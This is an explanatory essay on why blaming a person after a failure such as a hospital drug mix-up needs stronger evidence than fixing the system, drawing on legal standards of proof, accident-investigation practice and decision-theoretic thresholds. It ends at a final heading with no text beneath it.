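# Standards of evidence for assigning blame and for fixing systems after a failure

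## What separates the question of blame from the question of repair?

After a serious failure, such as a death in hospital, an air crash or the collapse of a company, an institution usually has to ask who was at fault and what should change. Blame is a finding that a particular person or body did wrong and may fairly face criticism or sanction for it. Repair is a change to rules, equipment, training or organisation meant to make future failures less likely or less harmful. One inquiry often has to address both questions, and many of the same facts are relevant to each. But evidence that is strong enough to justify a repair may be far too weak to justify blame, and lawyers, safety scientists and philosophers have all had to deal with this difference.

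In an invented case, a nurse on a night shift goes to the ward's medicine cupboard for a prescribed drug. A different drug is next to it, in a vial of the same size with the same blue cap. The nurse picks up the wrong vial and injects the contents, and the patient dies. At first, the hospital knows only that the patient is dead and that an empty vial of the wrong drug is in the bin. The hospital must decide whether to blame the nurse and whether to keep the two drugs on separate shelves.

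### What the hospital has to show

To blame the nurse, the hospital has to show:

- that this nurse, and not a colleague on the same shift, gave the injection;
- that the syringe held the wrong drug;
- that the drug killed the patient, who was already ill;
- that the nurse knew of the mix-up or should have noticed it;
- that the nurse had a real alternative, such as time and light enough to read the label.

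To separate the vials, it has to show:

- that people can confuse the two drugs where they now stand;
- that the confusion can happen again;
- that moving one of them would make it rarer, at a cost the ward can bear.

The standard for blame is much higher still in criminal law. In England and Wales, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) can charge nurses, among others, over a patient's death. Under its guidance, *Gross Negligence Manslaughter*, the prosecution must prove a duty of care, a negligent breach of that duty, a serious and obvious risk of death that was foreseeable, a causal link between the breach and the death, and conduct that was "truly exceptionally bad". Even very serious mistakes are not enough. In one case that the guidance cites, the judge told jurors to acquit unless they were sure that the patient would have survived with good treatment. In another, *R v Rose* (2017), the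 Court of Appeal quashed a conviction because a jury must judge the risk only on knowledge at the time of the breach, not on what the defendant would have learned from a test she failed to do. A novice's lack of training does not lower the standard of care, though it can bear on whether the breach was gross. An employer needs to prove far less to reprimand a nurse, but the reprimand still rests on a claim about one person on one night.

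The case for moving the vials does not involve the nurse. In a similar case from real hospitals, the US drug regulator, the FDA (2020), warned that staff had injected tranexamic acid, which reduces bleeding, into patients' spines instead of an anaesthetic. The error can cause seizures, paraplegia and death. The FDA wrote only that similar caps and packaging, and storage close together, "may" contribute to the mix-ups, but that was enough for it to advise hospitals to store the drug apart from others, with the labels visible so that staff don't rely on cap colour to identify it. It made no finding about any doctor or nurse.

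Evidence of such a hazard need not come from a death. In the interview study *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?*, four of the nursing staff described picking errors that arose because prepared syringes and other medicines lay next to each other. There is also little doubt that the spinal mix-ups can recur, since the FDA was still receiving reports of them in February 2025. The FDA has since added its most prominent kind of warning to the drug's prescribing information, according to *Preventing Wrong Drug-Wrong Route Errors Involving Tranexamic Acid and Local Anesthetics*, published by the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation in the US. In Britain, Pfizer warned of fatal mix-ups in a letter dated 30 April 2026, written on behalf of the companies that sell the drug, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Manufacturer to warn of fatal adverse reactions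 from blood-clotting drug*.

It is less certain whether separate storage works. *Learning without Borders*, a review of error reporting in the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, describes a remote hospital where six patients received insulin over two days instead of a tetanus vaccine. All six recovered. The team found that both drugs sat on the same refrigerator shelf, moved the insulin, and had a registered nurse hand out the vaccine from then on. The case shows that the change took little effort, but gives little evidence of how many errors it prevented. There is better evidence for removing concentrated potassium chloride from hospital wards, and the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory credits the limits on access with a fall in fatal errors. That evidence involves a different drug and a more drastic step, so it supports separate storage only by analogy, but this is probably enough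 to justify a change that takes a few minutes and some shelf space.

### Neither finding implies the other

In a variant of the invented case, the pharmacy put the wrong label on the vial before it reached the ward, and the nurse read the label carefully. The shelf then played no part in the death, so the death is no longer evidence against it, and the hospital has slightly less reason to worry about the shelf. But the two blue-capped vials still stand side by side, and the next nurse can still confuse them.

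Now suppose that the ward already kept the drugs apart and had a barcode scanner at every bed, and that the nurse was drunk and overrode the scanner's alarm. The nurse is plainly to blame. The hospital should ask why anyone can override the alarm, but it may find a good reason, such as emergencies, and conclude that no further change is worthwhile.

The factors that contributed to an accident can differ from the problems worth fixing afterwards. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigates transport accidents to prevent more of them, and does not determine blame or liability. Its *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008) describes a Boeing 747 that overran a runway at Bangkok in 1999. The investigators identified the runway's lack of grooves as a safety issue, meaning a weakness in an organisation or system that could cause future harm, although they did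 not think it had contributed to the overrun. They included heavy rain and several of the crew's actions among the contributing factors, roughly those without which the accident would probably not have happened, but did not class them as safety issues.

The separation dates back at least to January 1910, when a coroner's jury in Fulham, London, heard that a doctor had made up a medicine with strychnine solution when he meant to use chloroform water. He admitted that the two bottles looked alike. *Regulations as to the Storage of Poisons* (1910) records that the jurors gave their verdict on the death and then added a request for a law requiring everyone to keep poisons in bottles that are easy to tell apart. Pharmacists already had to mark their poison bottles, but doctors who dispensed medicines did not.

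People nonetheless often treat a finding about blame as if it settled the question of repair. The blogger Linch, in *Bad Problems Don't Stop Being Bad Because Somebody's Wrong About Fault Analysis* (2026), gives the example of a reader who complains about a misleading headline and is told that journalists do not write their own headlines. The reply clears the journalist, but the headline is still misleading. Linch uses the term "explanation-as-exoneration" for this mistake of assuming that an explanation of why something happened settles whether it should have happened.

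A commenter on the essay rightly objected that someone who has the causes wrong may propose a repair that makes matters worse, such as giving more power to the group that created the problem. The findings for blame and repair do overlap here, because the last item on the list for repair is a causal claim. If nurses on the ward confuse the drugs because the printed names are nearly identical, moving a vial to another shelf may achieve little. So the hospital needs a roughly correct account of how people come to pick the wrong vial. It can get that from other wards and from near misses, without learning what this nurse saw or thought that night.

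### Cause, foreseeability and what to do now

"Was it a mistake to store the vials together?" can mean at least three things. The person asking may want to know whether the storage played a part in this death, whether whoever arranged the shelf should have seen the danger, or whether the ward should store the drugs differently now. The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another, but people who have answered one often believe they have answered all of them.

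In one ATSB example, a train driver arrives ten minutes late for work, so the train leaves ten minutes late and hits a bus at a level crossing. The collision would not have happened if the driver had been on time, but nobody could have foreseen that lateness would lead to a crash, and a campaign for punctuality would not make level crossings safer. In another example, a crew takes off in a crosswind of 25 knots, above the company limit of 20, and the aircraft strikes objects that maintenance workers have left on the runway. The crew broke a rule that deserves attention because strong crosswinds are dangerous, but the breach explains only the timing of the collision.

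Lawyers also separate some of these questions. The ATSB quotes the American legal scholar Richard Wright, who in 1988 divided liability for negligence and similar wrongs into three inquiries: whether the defendant behaved wrongfully, whether the wrongful part of the behaviour contributed to the injury, and whether some principle or policy still relieves the defendant of liability. Only the second is about causes, and many lawyers doubt that it can be kept free of value judgments. In 1991 Australia's High Court declined to make the "but for" test (would the harm have happened but for this act?) the exclusive test of causation, and its chief justice argued that value judgments have a place even in deciding what caused what. If he was right, cause and fault are not fully separate questions. Repair is still separate from both, because none of Wright's inquiries is about what anyone should do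 next.

The Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC), which regulates nurses in the United Kingdom, considers a nurse's past conduct and future risk in the same hearing. Its panels decide first what happened, then whether the facts amount to misconduct or another recognised failing, and finally whether the nurse poses a current or continuing risk. NMC guidance describes a prison nurse who, eight years earlier, had failed to ensure that staff kept watching a prisoner who had swallowed an unknown substance. The prisoner needed hospital treatment. The panel finds the charges proved and the misconduct serious, but it may not need to find the nurse unfit to practise, because she has since retrained and worked without any concerns. Witnesses also describe staff shortages and systemic problems at the prison. These problems are relevant to how the panel judges the nurse, but a finding about her would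 not fix them. In the last step, the panel can also consider more than safety, and may find a nurse unfit to practise in order to maintain public confidence in the profession.

### Standards of proof and standards of evidence

A standard of proof is how probable a claim must be before a decision-maker treats it as established. The legal guide *Personal Injury* lists the standards in American law in order. The lowest are reasonable suspicion, which lets the police stop someone, and probable cause, which lets them make an arrest or a search. In most civil cases, the claim must be more likely true than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities or, in America, the preponderance of the evidence.

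Some civil claims need "clear and convincing" evidence. Justia's *Evidentiary Standards and Burdens of Proof in Legal Proceedings* defines this as substantially more likely than not, while the Ninth Circuit's *1.7 Burden of Proof*, an instruction for juries in US federal courts, describes it as a firm belief that the claim is "highly probable". A criminal conviction requires the highest standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts in Britain and Australia mostly use only the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judges are very reluctant to attach numbers to any of these standards. American research summarised by the ATSB puts the balance of probabilities at or just above 50 per cent, clear and convincing evidence at about 66, and proof beyond reasonable doubt at 90 or more.

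A standard of evidence sets how much evidence, and of what quality, a decision-maker needs before the standard of proof can count as met. Suppose one tired colleague recalls seeing the nurse at the cupboard. A panel might think it more likely than not that this nurse drew up the drug, and still refuse to end a career on a single recollection when nobody has tested the syringe or checked the cupboard's log. Australian courts call this caution the Briginshaw principle, after a 1938 case about adultery. On the usual reading, a grave allegation in a civil case still needs to be proved only on the balance of probabilities, but the court requires stronger evidence before it accepts that this standard has been met.

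Hearings for British nurses show that a standard of proof applies to questions of fact. The *Health Act 1999* sets the civil standard for these hearings, and in *Chuah v Nursing and Midwifery Council* the court describes an earlier hearing in which the panel applied it to the facts before the separate stages on fitness and sanction. According to WLR Daily's report of *Moyo v Nursing and Midwifery Council* (2015), the High Court held that there is no formal burden or standard of proof at the sanction stage, and that the panel must use its professional judgment about what would protect the public in a proportionate way. A choice about what to do next, such as the decision to move the vials, can be wise or foolish on the evidence without anyone having proved it. How sure the hospital should be before it acts depends on what it could lose by acting needlessly or by failing to act when it should.

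### Many hands and missing evidence

One inquiry may answer everything about a failure on a small ward, but that is much harder for a large failure. *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Royakkers, Zwart et al.) describes situations in which a group can reasonably bear moral responsibility for an outcome although none of its members can. Even the invented death involved more people than the nurse. A manufacturer chose the blue cap, a buyer switched to the cheaper brand, a pharmacist filled the shelf and a manager left one nurse alone at night. Each may have acted reasonably given what they knew.

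The causal question can fail in the same way. *A Logical Study of Moral Responsibility* gives the hypothetical example of three firms that each release a toxin into a river, where any two releases are enough to cause the harm but one is not. If any one firm had released nothing, the harm would still have happened, so by the "but for" test no firm caused it. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed better tests, which count each firm as a cause because its release is a necessary part of a pair sufficient for the harm. An official who wants to keep the river clean can limit the discharges before they agree on a test.

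A gap in the evidence should normally count in favour of the accused when assigning blame, but it has no such meaning when deciding what to repair. Gaps are to be expected in both. The ATSB cites a textbook on legal proof by Anderson, Schum and Twining for the view that evidence is always incomplete, often ambiguous and commonly in conflict with itself, and finds the same in accident work. Its *Investigation report terminology* has a separate category, "other factors that increased risk", for dangers that investigators could not show to have contributed. Some of these probably had no influence on the accident. For others the evidence was too thin to tell, and the bureau warns readers not to assume that a factor in this category played no part.

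## Why should blame need stronger proof than a repair?

A hospital that blames the wrong nurse may end an innocent person's career, which is much worse than losing a few minutes by moving a vial from a shelf where it posed no danger. In decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, the standard of proof depends on how harmful such mistakes are compared with the opposite ones, letting off a guilty nurse or leaving a real hazard in place. Blame usually needs stronger proof than a repair, but not always, because some repairs are very expensive.

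### The threshold for blame

Let p be the probability that the nurse in the invented case did wrong. Sanctioning a guilty nurse brings some benefit B compared with letting the nurse off, for instance because it protects later patients or deters other staff from carelessness. Sanctioning an innocent nurse does some harm C compared with clearing them. The hospital gains B with probability p and causes C with probability 1 − p, so on average a sanction does more good than harm when

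pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C/(B + C).

If B and C are equal, the threshold is 0.5, which is the balance of probabilities. If C is larger, the threshold is higher. Only the ratio between them matters, so doubling both leaves the threshold unchanged. High stakes alone therefore don't justify the high criminal standard, though courts and textbooks often cite them, because high stakes also make it worse to acquit the guilty, as Kaplow (2012) points out in *Burden of Proof*. Similarly, a patient's death calls for stronger proof against the nurse only if it makes a wrongful sanction worse by a larger factor than it makes a wrongful release.

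The American law professor John Kaplan derived the standard of proof this way in a 1968 article, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process". MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13*, a set of class notes on the article, gives his formula as P > 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the disutility of acquitting a guilty person and Di the disutility of convicting an innocent one. With B in place of Dg and C in place of Di, this is the formula above. Two years later, Justice Harlan of the US Supreme Court reasoned similarly. He thought a mistaken verdict in a private suit for money was equally serious whichever side it favoured, but that a mistaken criminal verdict was not. *Session 13* also gives a reason for the difference. After an injury someone has to bear the cost, so a civil court that rejects a claim leaves the victim to pay, whereas a criminal court that lacks evidence need not punish anyone.

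The best-known figure for the criminal ratio comes from the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". If this means that C is ten times B, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) observe that judges who refuse to define reasonable doubt readily endorse precise ratios between the two kinds of error, including Blackstone's.

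The number of guilty people who go free for every innocent person convicted depends on how strong the evidence is in the cases that come to court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* therefore warns against assuming that a threshold of 0.91 will produce a ratio of ten to one. If a court hears a hundred cases and guilt is 95 per cent probable in each, it will convict all hundred defendants. About five of them will be innocent, and no guilty person will go free.

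The threshold also depends on the value of correct verdicts. Kaplan compared only the two mistakes, and later critics objected that correct verdicts have value too. B and C as defined here allow for this, since each is the difference in value between a right decision and a wrong one. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, reports an example in which a false conviction scores −10, a false acquittal −1, a true acquittal 0 and a true conviction +1. The false conviction is still ten times as bad as the false acquittal, but B is now 2 and C is 10, so the threshold drops from 0.91 to 0.83. Other plausible scores for the correct verdicts, with the same ten-to-one ratio between the mistakes, put it anywhere from 0.55 to 0.95. The figure of 0.91 is therefore best taken as an example of a high standard rather than a precise threshold.

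In the formula, p is the probability that the whole accusation is true. The hospital had to show five things about the nurse. If each were 90 per cent probable and independent of the others, the probability that all five were true would be 59 per cent. Even a p above the threshold may not justify blame if it comes from statistical evidence alone, such as the nurse's membership of a group in which wrongdoing is common.

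### The threshold for repair

The hospital pays the cost of a repair, K, whether or not the hazard turns out to be real. Let L be the future loss it should expect if the hazard is real and nobody does anything, and let e be the share of that loss that the repair would prevent. If p is now the probability that the hazard is real, the repair is worth making when

peL > K, or equivalently p > K/(eL).

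Suppose that new drug cabinets for every ward would cost £50,000. If staff are prone to confuse the vials, the hospital expects future harm worth £2 million, and the cabinets would prevent half of it, so eL is £1 million. The threshold for buying them is then 0.05. Even if the hospital thinks the hazard is only 30 per cent likely to be real, the cabinets would prevent £300,000 of harm on average. If it also thinks the nurse is 30 per cent likely to have done wrong, that is far below the 0.91 threshold for blame, and below the balance of probabilities. The hospital should buy the cabinets and should not blame the nurse.

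If the cabinets cost £900,000, the threshold for buying them rises to 0.90, almost the same as the threshold for blame, and at a probability of 30 per cent the hospital should neither buy them nor blame anyone. At £950,000, the repair would need stronger proof than the sanction. Above £1 million, the cabinets would not be worth buying even if the hazard were certain. Weak evidence justifies a repair only when the repair costs little compared with the loss it would prevent, and some repairs turn out to be costly or useless.

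The example uses 30 per cent for both probabilities only to make the comparison easy. One is about what a particular nurse did on one night, and the other is about what staff on these wards are liable to do in future. The same evidence can raise one and lower the other. If the hospital learns that six other nurses have picked up the wrong vial this year, the shelf is almost certainly a hazard, but this nurse is less likely to have been unusually careless. If a camera recorded the nurse talking on the phone and never glancing at the label, the nurse is more likely to be at fault, and the death is weaker evidence that the shelf is a hazard.

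American law has a rule of the same form, called the Hand formula after the judge Learned Hand. Under it, someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. So a manager who leaves a cheap repair undone may deserve blame, but the hospital would need strong evidence about what that manager knew and did. The evidence scholar Risinger complains that putting the rule into symbols hid its assumptions, including the assumption that anyone has real numbers to multiply. K/(eL) is open to the same complaint. A hospital will seldom have a good estimate of e, and the formula leaves out any new danger that the repair creates. Where the threshold is 0.05 and p is 0.3, the estimates can be wrong by a factor of five without changing the answer. With the £900,000 cabinets, a buyer would need to be nearly certain of the hazard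 and confident of the other numbers.

### Decisions that can wait or be undone

Both formulas assume a single, irreversible choice, but institutions usually have other options. The harm of a wrongful sanction depends heavily on whether it can be undone. *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) traces the prominence of Blackstone's principle largely to a time when death was the only penalty for many crimes, and argues that this history does not justify the principle today. A hospital can lift a nurse's suspension. If wrongly suspending a nurse for a month does a quarter as much harm as suspending a dangerous one does good, the threshold for suspension is 0.2.

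The same evidence can therefore justify one step and not another. The course notes *Chapter 26 Blame* describe a man whom a security camera recorded beside a valuable jewel just before closing time on the night it disappeared. He had stood there on other evenings when nothing went missing, and burglars had robbed the shop before. The question in the notes is whether this would justify a search warrant, an arrest, a trial or imprisonment. A search would harm him much less than prison, so the recording might well be enough for a warrant but far too little for a conviction.

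Suspending a nurse is partly a sanction and partly a precaution. Kaplow discusses mixed cases like this, such as taking away a drunk driver's licence, which both punishes the driver and keeps them off the road. The right threshold in a mixed case reflects both effects and is closer to the ordinary threshold for the larger effect.

A trial lets a hospital gather evidence before committing to an expensive repair, roughly as a suspension lets it gather evidence before assigning blame. If the chance that the hazard is real is 30 per cent, the £900,000 cabinets are not worth buying. But suppose the hospital could try them on one ward and quickly learn for certain whether the hazard is real. It would then have a 30 per cent chance of buying the cabinets for a net gain of £100,000, and would otherwise leave things alone. The knowledge is therefore worth £30,000 on average, and the hospital should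 be willing to pay up to that much for it. Decision theorists call this the value of information. It is zero when nothing the hospital could learn would change its decision.

Perfect knowledge would spare the hospital a 70 per cent chance of wasting £50,000 on the cabinets, so it is worth £35,000. But if the harm that the cabinets could prevent would arise evenly over ten years, each year without them costs £30,000 on average. Even a free and conclusive inquiry that took a year would leave the hospital only £5,000 better off than buying the cabinets at once, and few year-long inquiries cost less than £5,000. The hospital should normally buy the cabinets and go on investigating afterwards.

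There is usually more reason to wait before assigning blame than before making a repair. If the hospital has taken the nurse off drug rounds, a month's delay puts no other patient at risk. More evidence is most useful when p is near the threshold, where a mistake is hardest to rule out and the evidence is most likely to change the decision. A panel that is 90 per cent sure of a nurse's guilt should have the syringe tested before it decides. The delay still does some harm, because memories fade and an innocent nurse spends the time under suspicion.

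### Deterrence and the chilling of harmless conduct

C/(B + C) compares the good and harm of a sanction in the case at hand, taking the past as given. Kaplow, who teaches law and economics at Harvard, argues that this is mostly the wrong comparison because sanctions matter chiefly when people expect them. A lower threshold makes a sanction more likely both for people who do harm and for people who do something harmless that looks similar. It therefore deters some harmful conduct but also "chills" some harmless conduct, as when doctors turn away high-risk patients for fear of a lawsuit.

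In his numerical example, a court begins to require slightly less evidence. For a harmful act, the expected sanction (its size multiplied by the chance of incurring it) rises from 100 to 110. This deters people to whom the act was worth between 100 and 110. If the act does 300 of harm to others, society gains about 195 each time someone gives it up. For a harmless act that resembles it, the expected sanction rises from 10 to 12, and society loses about 11 each time someone gives that up. The net effect depends on how many people give up each act. If ten people give up the harmful act and a hundred give up the harmless one, society gains about 1,950 and loses 1,100, so the lower threshold is an improvement. If two hundred give up the harmless act, society loses 2,200 and the lower threshold is a mistake.

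The calculation does not include the probability that this defendant did wrong. The best threshold could be far above 0.91 or far below 0.5. Kaplow would set it low where the harm is extreme and easy to deter and where a low threshold would discourage little useful activity. He also shows that a stricter threshold can increase the number of innocent people whom courts punish. It weakens deterrence, so more people do harm, which leads to more investigations, and some of those end with the wrong person punished.

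This is a strong objection to anyone who thinks that B and C can be worked out from a single case. A hospital that disciplines one nurse affects how hundreds of others behave, including whether they report their own mistakes. The objection is much weaker as practical advice, because Kaplow concedes that the evidence needed to set thresholds this way is not readily available, and a hospital has little idea how many careful nurses would leave if it punished on weaker proof. *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, a reply to his article, defends the existing system as a comparison of how plausible each side's story is, and argues that this suits the way people naturally reason. One good reason for a high threshold, which Kaplow himself gives, is that officials may want to use the courts against their opponents. A hospital that judges its own staff faces a milder version of this temptation,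 because a finding against a nurse may spare its managers scrutiny.

His argument is compatible with the low threshold for cheap repairs. For decisions about future conduct, such as whether to approve a drug or license a driver, he recommends weighing probabilities against benefits and harms, an approach similar to K/(eL). An examiner should be surer of a driver who will carry hazardous substances than of one who wants an ordinary licence. A cheap and safe treatment can make sense for patients who are unlikely to need it, while a risky one requires near certainty. He thinks it would be absurd to apply Blackstone's maxim to medicine and leave ten sick patients untreated to spare one healthy person an operation.

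### What does a wrongful conviction cost?

The formula for blame also needs a value for C, and people disagree widely about it. Nicita and Rizzolli (2014), in *In dubio pro reo*, note that proposed ratios between the two errors have ranged from 1 to 1,000. Jellema collects several ratios, along with a survey about physical restraints in psychiatric hospitals. In the survey, psychiatrists and former mental patients judged whether it was worse to restrain a patient needlessly or to fail to restrain one who needed it. The thresholds below come from putting each ratio into C/(B + C).

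| Source of the ratio | Harm of a wrongful sanction or restraint, compared with wrongly doing nothing | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Median psychiatrist | one seventh | 0.13 |
| Usual view of civil cases | equal | 0.50 |
| Voltaire | 2 times | 0.67 |
| Blackstone | 10 times | 0.91 |
| Benjamin Franklin | 100 times | 0.99 |
| Median former patient | 141 times | 0.99 |

The gap between the doctors and the people they might restrain suggests that how bad someone judges each mistake to be depends a good deal on which one they can imagine suffering. Jellema concludes that surveys cannot supply an agreed figure. He proposes instead that people choose values, see what standard follows, and revise the values if the standard seems unreasonable. He tests this on an imaginary law that would detain repeat violent offenders for up to two years. His starting values give a threshold of about 10 per cent,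 which he finds far too low, so he decides that a needless detention is seven times as bad as he had first assumed and arrives at about 50 per cent. A sceptic could fairly say that he chose the answer first and fitted the values to it. Jellema defends the method on the grounds that critics can now see the assumptions and challenge them.

Comparing blame with repair does not require an exact figure for the harm of a wrongful sanction. Above ten to one, even large disagreements about the ratio barely change the threshold. Moving from Blackstone's ratio to Franklin's raises it only from 0.91 to 0.99. To lower the threshold for blame to the 0.05 that was enough for the cheaper cabinets, someone would have to believe that letting one guilty person off is as bad as punishing nineteen innocent ones. Even the psychiatrists did not go that far, and they were considering a way to prevent violence,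 which is closer to a repair than to a punishment.

### Fairness as a right

Some critics object to setting the criminal standard of proof by weighing the harms of wrong verdicts. Ligertwood, in *The Uncertainty of Proof* (1976), considers a man on trial for burglary after a spate of break-ins. If he committed them all, acquitting him would do great harm. A jury might think that convicting him would do him little harm even if he is innocent, since he has a bad reputation, no job and no family to support. The first harm is then larger than the second, and Kaplan's formula would let the jury convict him on slight evidence. Ligertwood objects that the criminal standard is fixed, and that the law has never lowered it for defendants who have less to lose. He sees more room for Kaplan's approach in Australian civil cases, where judges do consider how serious the consequences of a finding would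 be.

Kaplan accepted that the required probability would vary with the crime and even with the defendant. His followers can avoid the worst of Ligertwood's example by fixing one threshold in advance for a whole class of cases, so that nobody faces a weaker standard for being poor or disliked. But a large enough benefit from punishment would still lower the threshold for the entire class. The legal scholar Findlay, quoted on the blog Quantitative Jurisprudence, rejects the method altogether. Findlay argues that even if someone could measure the harm of wrongful convictions and the harm of crimes by people wrongly acquitted, those weights would not justify a burden of proof. In *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), Tribe likewise concluded that mathematical methods conflict too deeply with other values of the trial for courts to use them generally, even if they made verdicts more accurate.

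This position is difficult to maintain because any institution that punishes people will sometimes punish the innocent. If a right against wrongful punishment required certainty, it would forbid all punishment, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Robert Nozick, a philosopher known for his defence of individual rights, suggested choosing the system that minimises the undeserved harm each person can expect, whether from wrongful punishment or from crime. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, keeps the decision-theoretic method but would have judges minimise expected "justice costs". This may not satisfy someone who believes in a right, because if injustice is a cost, a big enough gain can outweigh it.

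A hospital can act without settling this dispute. It can require strong proof before blaming anyone, whatever the benefits of blame, and choose repairs by weighing their benefits and drawbacks. If the accused has a right to strong proof, the gap between the two standards is wider, because moving a vial violates nobody's rights. A "repair" that permanently bars one named nurse from handling drugs is harder to justify. Even if the hospital means it as a precaution, it can damage the nurse's career as much as a punishment would, so it should need similar proof.

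## Does blame need a different kind of evidence?

The thresholds for blame and repair both apply to a probability, regardless of where it came from. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a case in which disregarding the source seems to be a mistake. Of the 1,000 people in the seats at a rodeo, 499 paid and 501 climbed over the fence. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can testify about any particular spectator. The organisers sue one spectator, A, for the price of admission.

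On these figures, the probability that A did not pay is 0.501, just enough to meet the balance of probabilities standard. Cohen thought it "manifestly unjust" for A to lose. The organisers could win the same case against everyone in the seats and so collect 1,000 admission fees, even though 499 people had already paid. According to *Statistical evidence and the problem of specification* (2021), almost all of the hundreds of articles on the subject discuss this example.

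The problem remains even when the probability is far above half. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) uses a version in which only ten of a thousand spectators bought tickets. The probability that a given spectator did not buy one is 0.99, well above the 0.91 that follows from Blackstone's ratio, but it still seems wrong to convict someone on a headcount. A video of that person climbing the fence would be enough, even if such videos were no more reliable than the headcount. The headcount is statistical evidence and does not tie that person to the act.

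Courts have mostly shared this reluctance. In 1941 a bus forced a Massachusetts driver into a parked car and did not stop. She sued Rapid Transit. It was the only company that ran a bus line on that street, so the bus was more likely than not to be its. She lost, and in 1945 the state's highest court upheld the decision, although it accepted that the "mathematical chances" perhaps somewhat favoured her.

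### The case for a turnstile

The rodeo's organisers also have to decide whether to install a turnstile and a higher fence. If admission costs £10, they lost £5,010 at one show because 501 people didn't pay. If the new entrance makes even half of those people pay in future, it will bring in about £2,500 a show, so it is a good investment at any ordinary price. The headcount is enough evidence for this decision, although it is too weak to support a claim against A.

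Suppose that at one rodeo A paid and B, in the next seat, did not, while at another B paid and A did not. A court that knew the truth would give opposite verdicts in the two cases. The organisers would have the same reason to install the turnstile in both, because that reason does not depend on who climbed the fence. They can be certain that the entrance is a weakness while being almost completely unsure whether any given person in the seats paid. Enoch and colleagues accept that basing some decisions about precautions on statistics raises no suspicion at all.

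Cohen traced the problem with blame to the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its opposite add up to 1. Under that rule, the two sides in a lawsuit divide a fixed amount of merit, and A loses because the organisers' share is larger by 0.002. Cohen wanted courts to use an "inductive" kind of probability instead, which measures how strong a case each side has made. By that measure, the organisers have made almost no case against A in particular. Most later writers have kept ordinary probability and looked for something that a witness supplies and a headcount does not.

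### What does a witness add?

A court may hold the Blue Bus Company liable if a witness who is right 70 per cent of the time identifies the bus involved as one of the company's. It usually will not if the only evidence is that the company owns 70 per cent of the buses in the area, even though the risk of error is the same.

Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, thought that the difference lay in causes. In her example, a taxi weaves across the road at night and makes a driver crash. The driver could not see its colour, but six out of ten taxis in town belong to Red Cab and the rest to Green Cab. That proportion did not result from the accident or help to bring it about. Thomson describes three kinds of fact that would point to Red Cab itself:

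- A witness saw a red taxi, so the colour of the taxi caused the witness's belief.
- Red Cab held a party for its drivers that evening which turned into a drunken brawl, so the party helps to explain the accident.
- A driver who seemed drunk crashed a red taxi four blocks further on soon afterwards, so the same drunkenness explains both crashes.

The headcount at the rodeo fails Thomson's test because A's climbing the fence would not explain why 499 people paid, and their payments would not explain why A climbed. A scrap of A's jacket on top of the fence would pass because A's climbing would explain how it got there.

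Enoch and colleagues prefer a test philosophers call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person probably wouldn't have held it if it were false. Suppose someone believes that a lottery ticket has lost only because the odds against it were a million to one. Most people would say this person doesn't know it has lost. Someone who read the winning numbers in a newspaper does know, even if the chance of a misprint means the probability that the ticket lost is exactly the same. If the ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its number, but the odds would have been the same. Similarly, if A had paid, a video would not show A on the fence, but the headcount would have changed by only one.

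Martin Smith (2018), in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, gives a case that this test gets wrong. During a riot, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop, but the till recorded only one sale. The police stop Joe, who has one of the televisions. Suppose Joe stole it on impulse and would otherwise have left with nothing. If he had not stolen it, the police would not have found him with a television, so the evidence against him is sensitive. It still seems wrong to convict him on it. Conversely, a witness may truthfully report seeing a Blue Bus, but out of spite would have said the same whatever bus she saw. Her evidence is not sensitive, but a court that does not know about her grudge can reasonably accept it.

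Smith's more basic objection is that a court cannot tell whether the evidence against Joe is sensitive without first deciding whether Joe is guilty. Enoch and colleagues reply to part of this by claiming only that good testimony is sensitive. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) also defend their account against the legal scholar Michael Pardo, who thinks what matters is safety, which means roughly that the belief could not easily have been false.

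Instead of sensitivity, Smith proposes asking whether an error would need explaining. If a witness identified a Blue Bus and the bus belonged to someone else, there must be an explanation, such as a lie, a hallucination or a false logo. If A turns out to have paid for the rodeo, nothing needs explaining, because 499 people paid. Likewise, Joe could just happen to be the one customer who paid. In Smith's terms, the witness's evidence has "normic support", which the headcount lacks. A court can look for normic support in the evidence itself, without assuming anything about guilt, so it is more useful than sensitivity for reaching a verdict.

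The three tests agree about the rodeo but not about DNA. Suppose police compare a DNA sample from a crime scene with a database and get a "cold hit", a match with a man who has no other known connection to the crime. The profile's rarity matters a great deal. Thomson imagines a killer with a set of physical features that only one man in ten million has. Among a billion men, a hundred would have them, so without other evidence the probability that any given one of these men is the killer is only 0.01. But if the features are so rare that only one living man is likely to have them, she counts a sighting of them as evidence against him in particular. A sufficiently rare DNA profile should pass her test for the same reason.

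Enoch and colleagues also accept DNA evidence, because if the man had not committed the crime, the police would probably not have found his DNA there. Smith's test rules out a conviction on a cold hit alone, because two people can share a DNA profile by chance, and that coincidence needs no further explanation. American courts have convicted people on little more than a cold hit, and Smith concedes that this could be a reason to doubt his test rather than the convictions.

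### Why should it matter?

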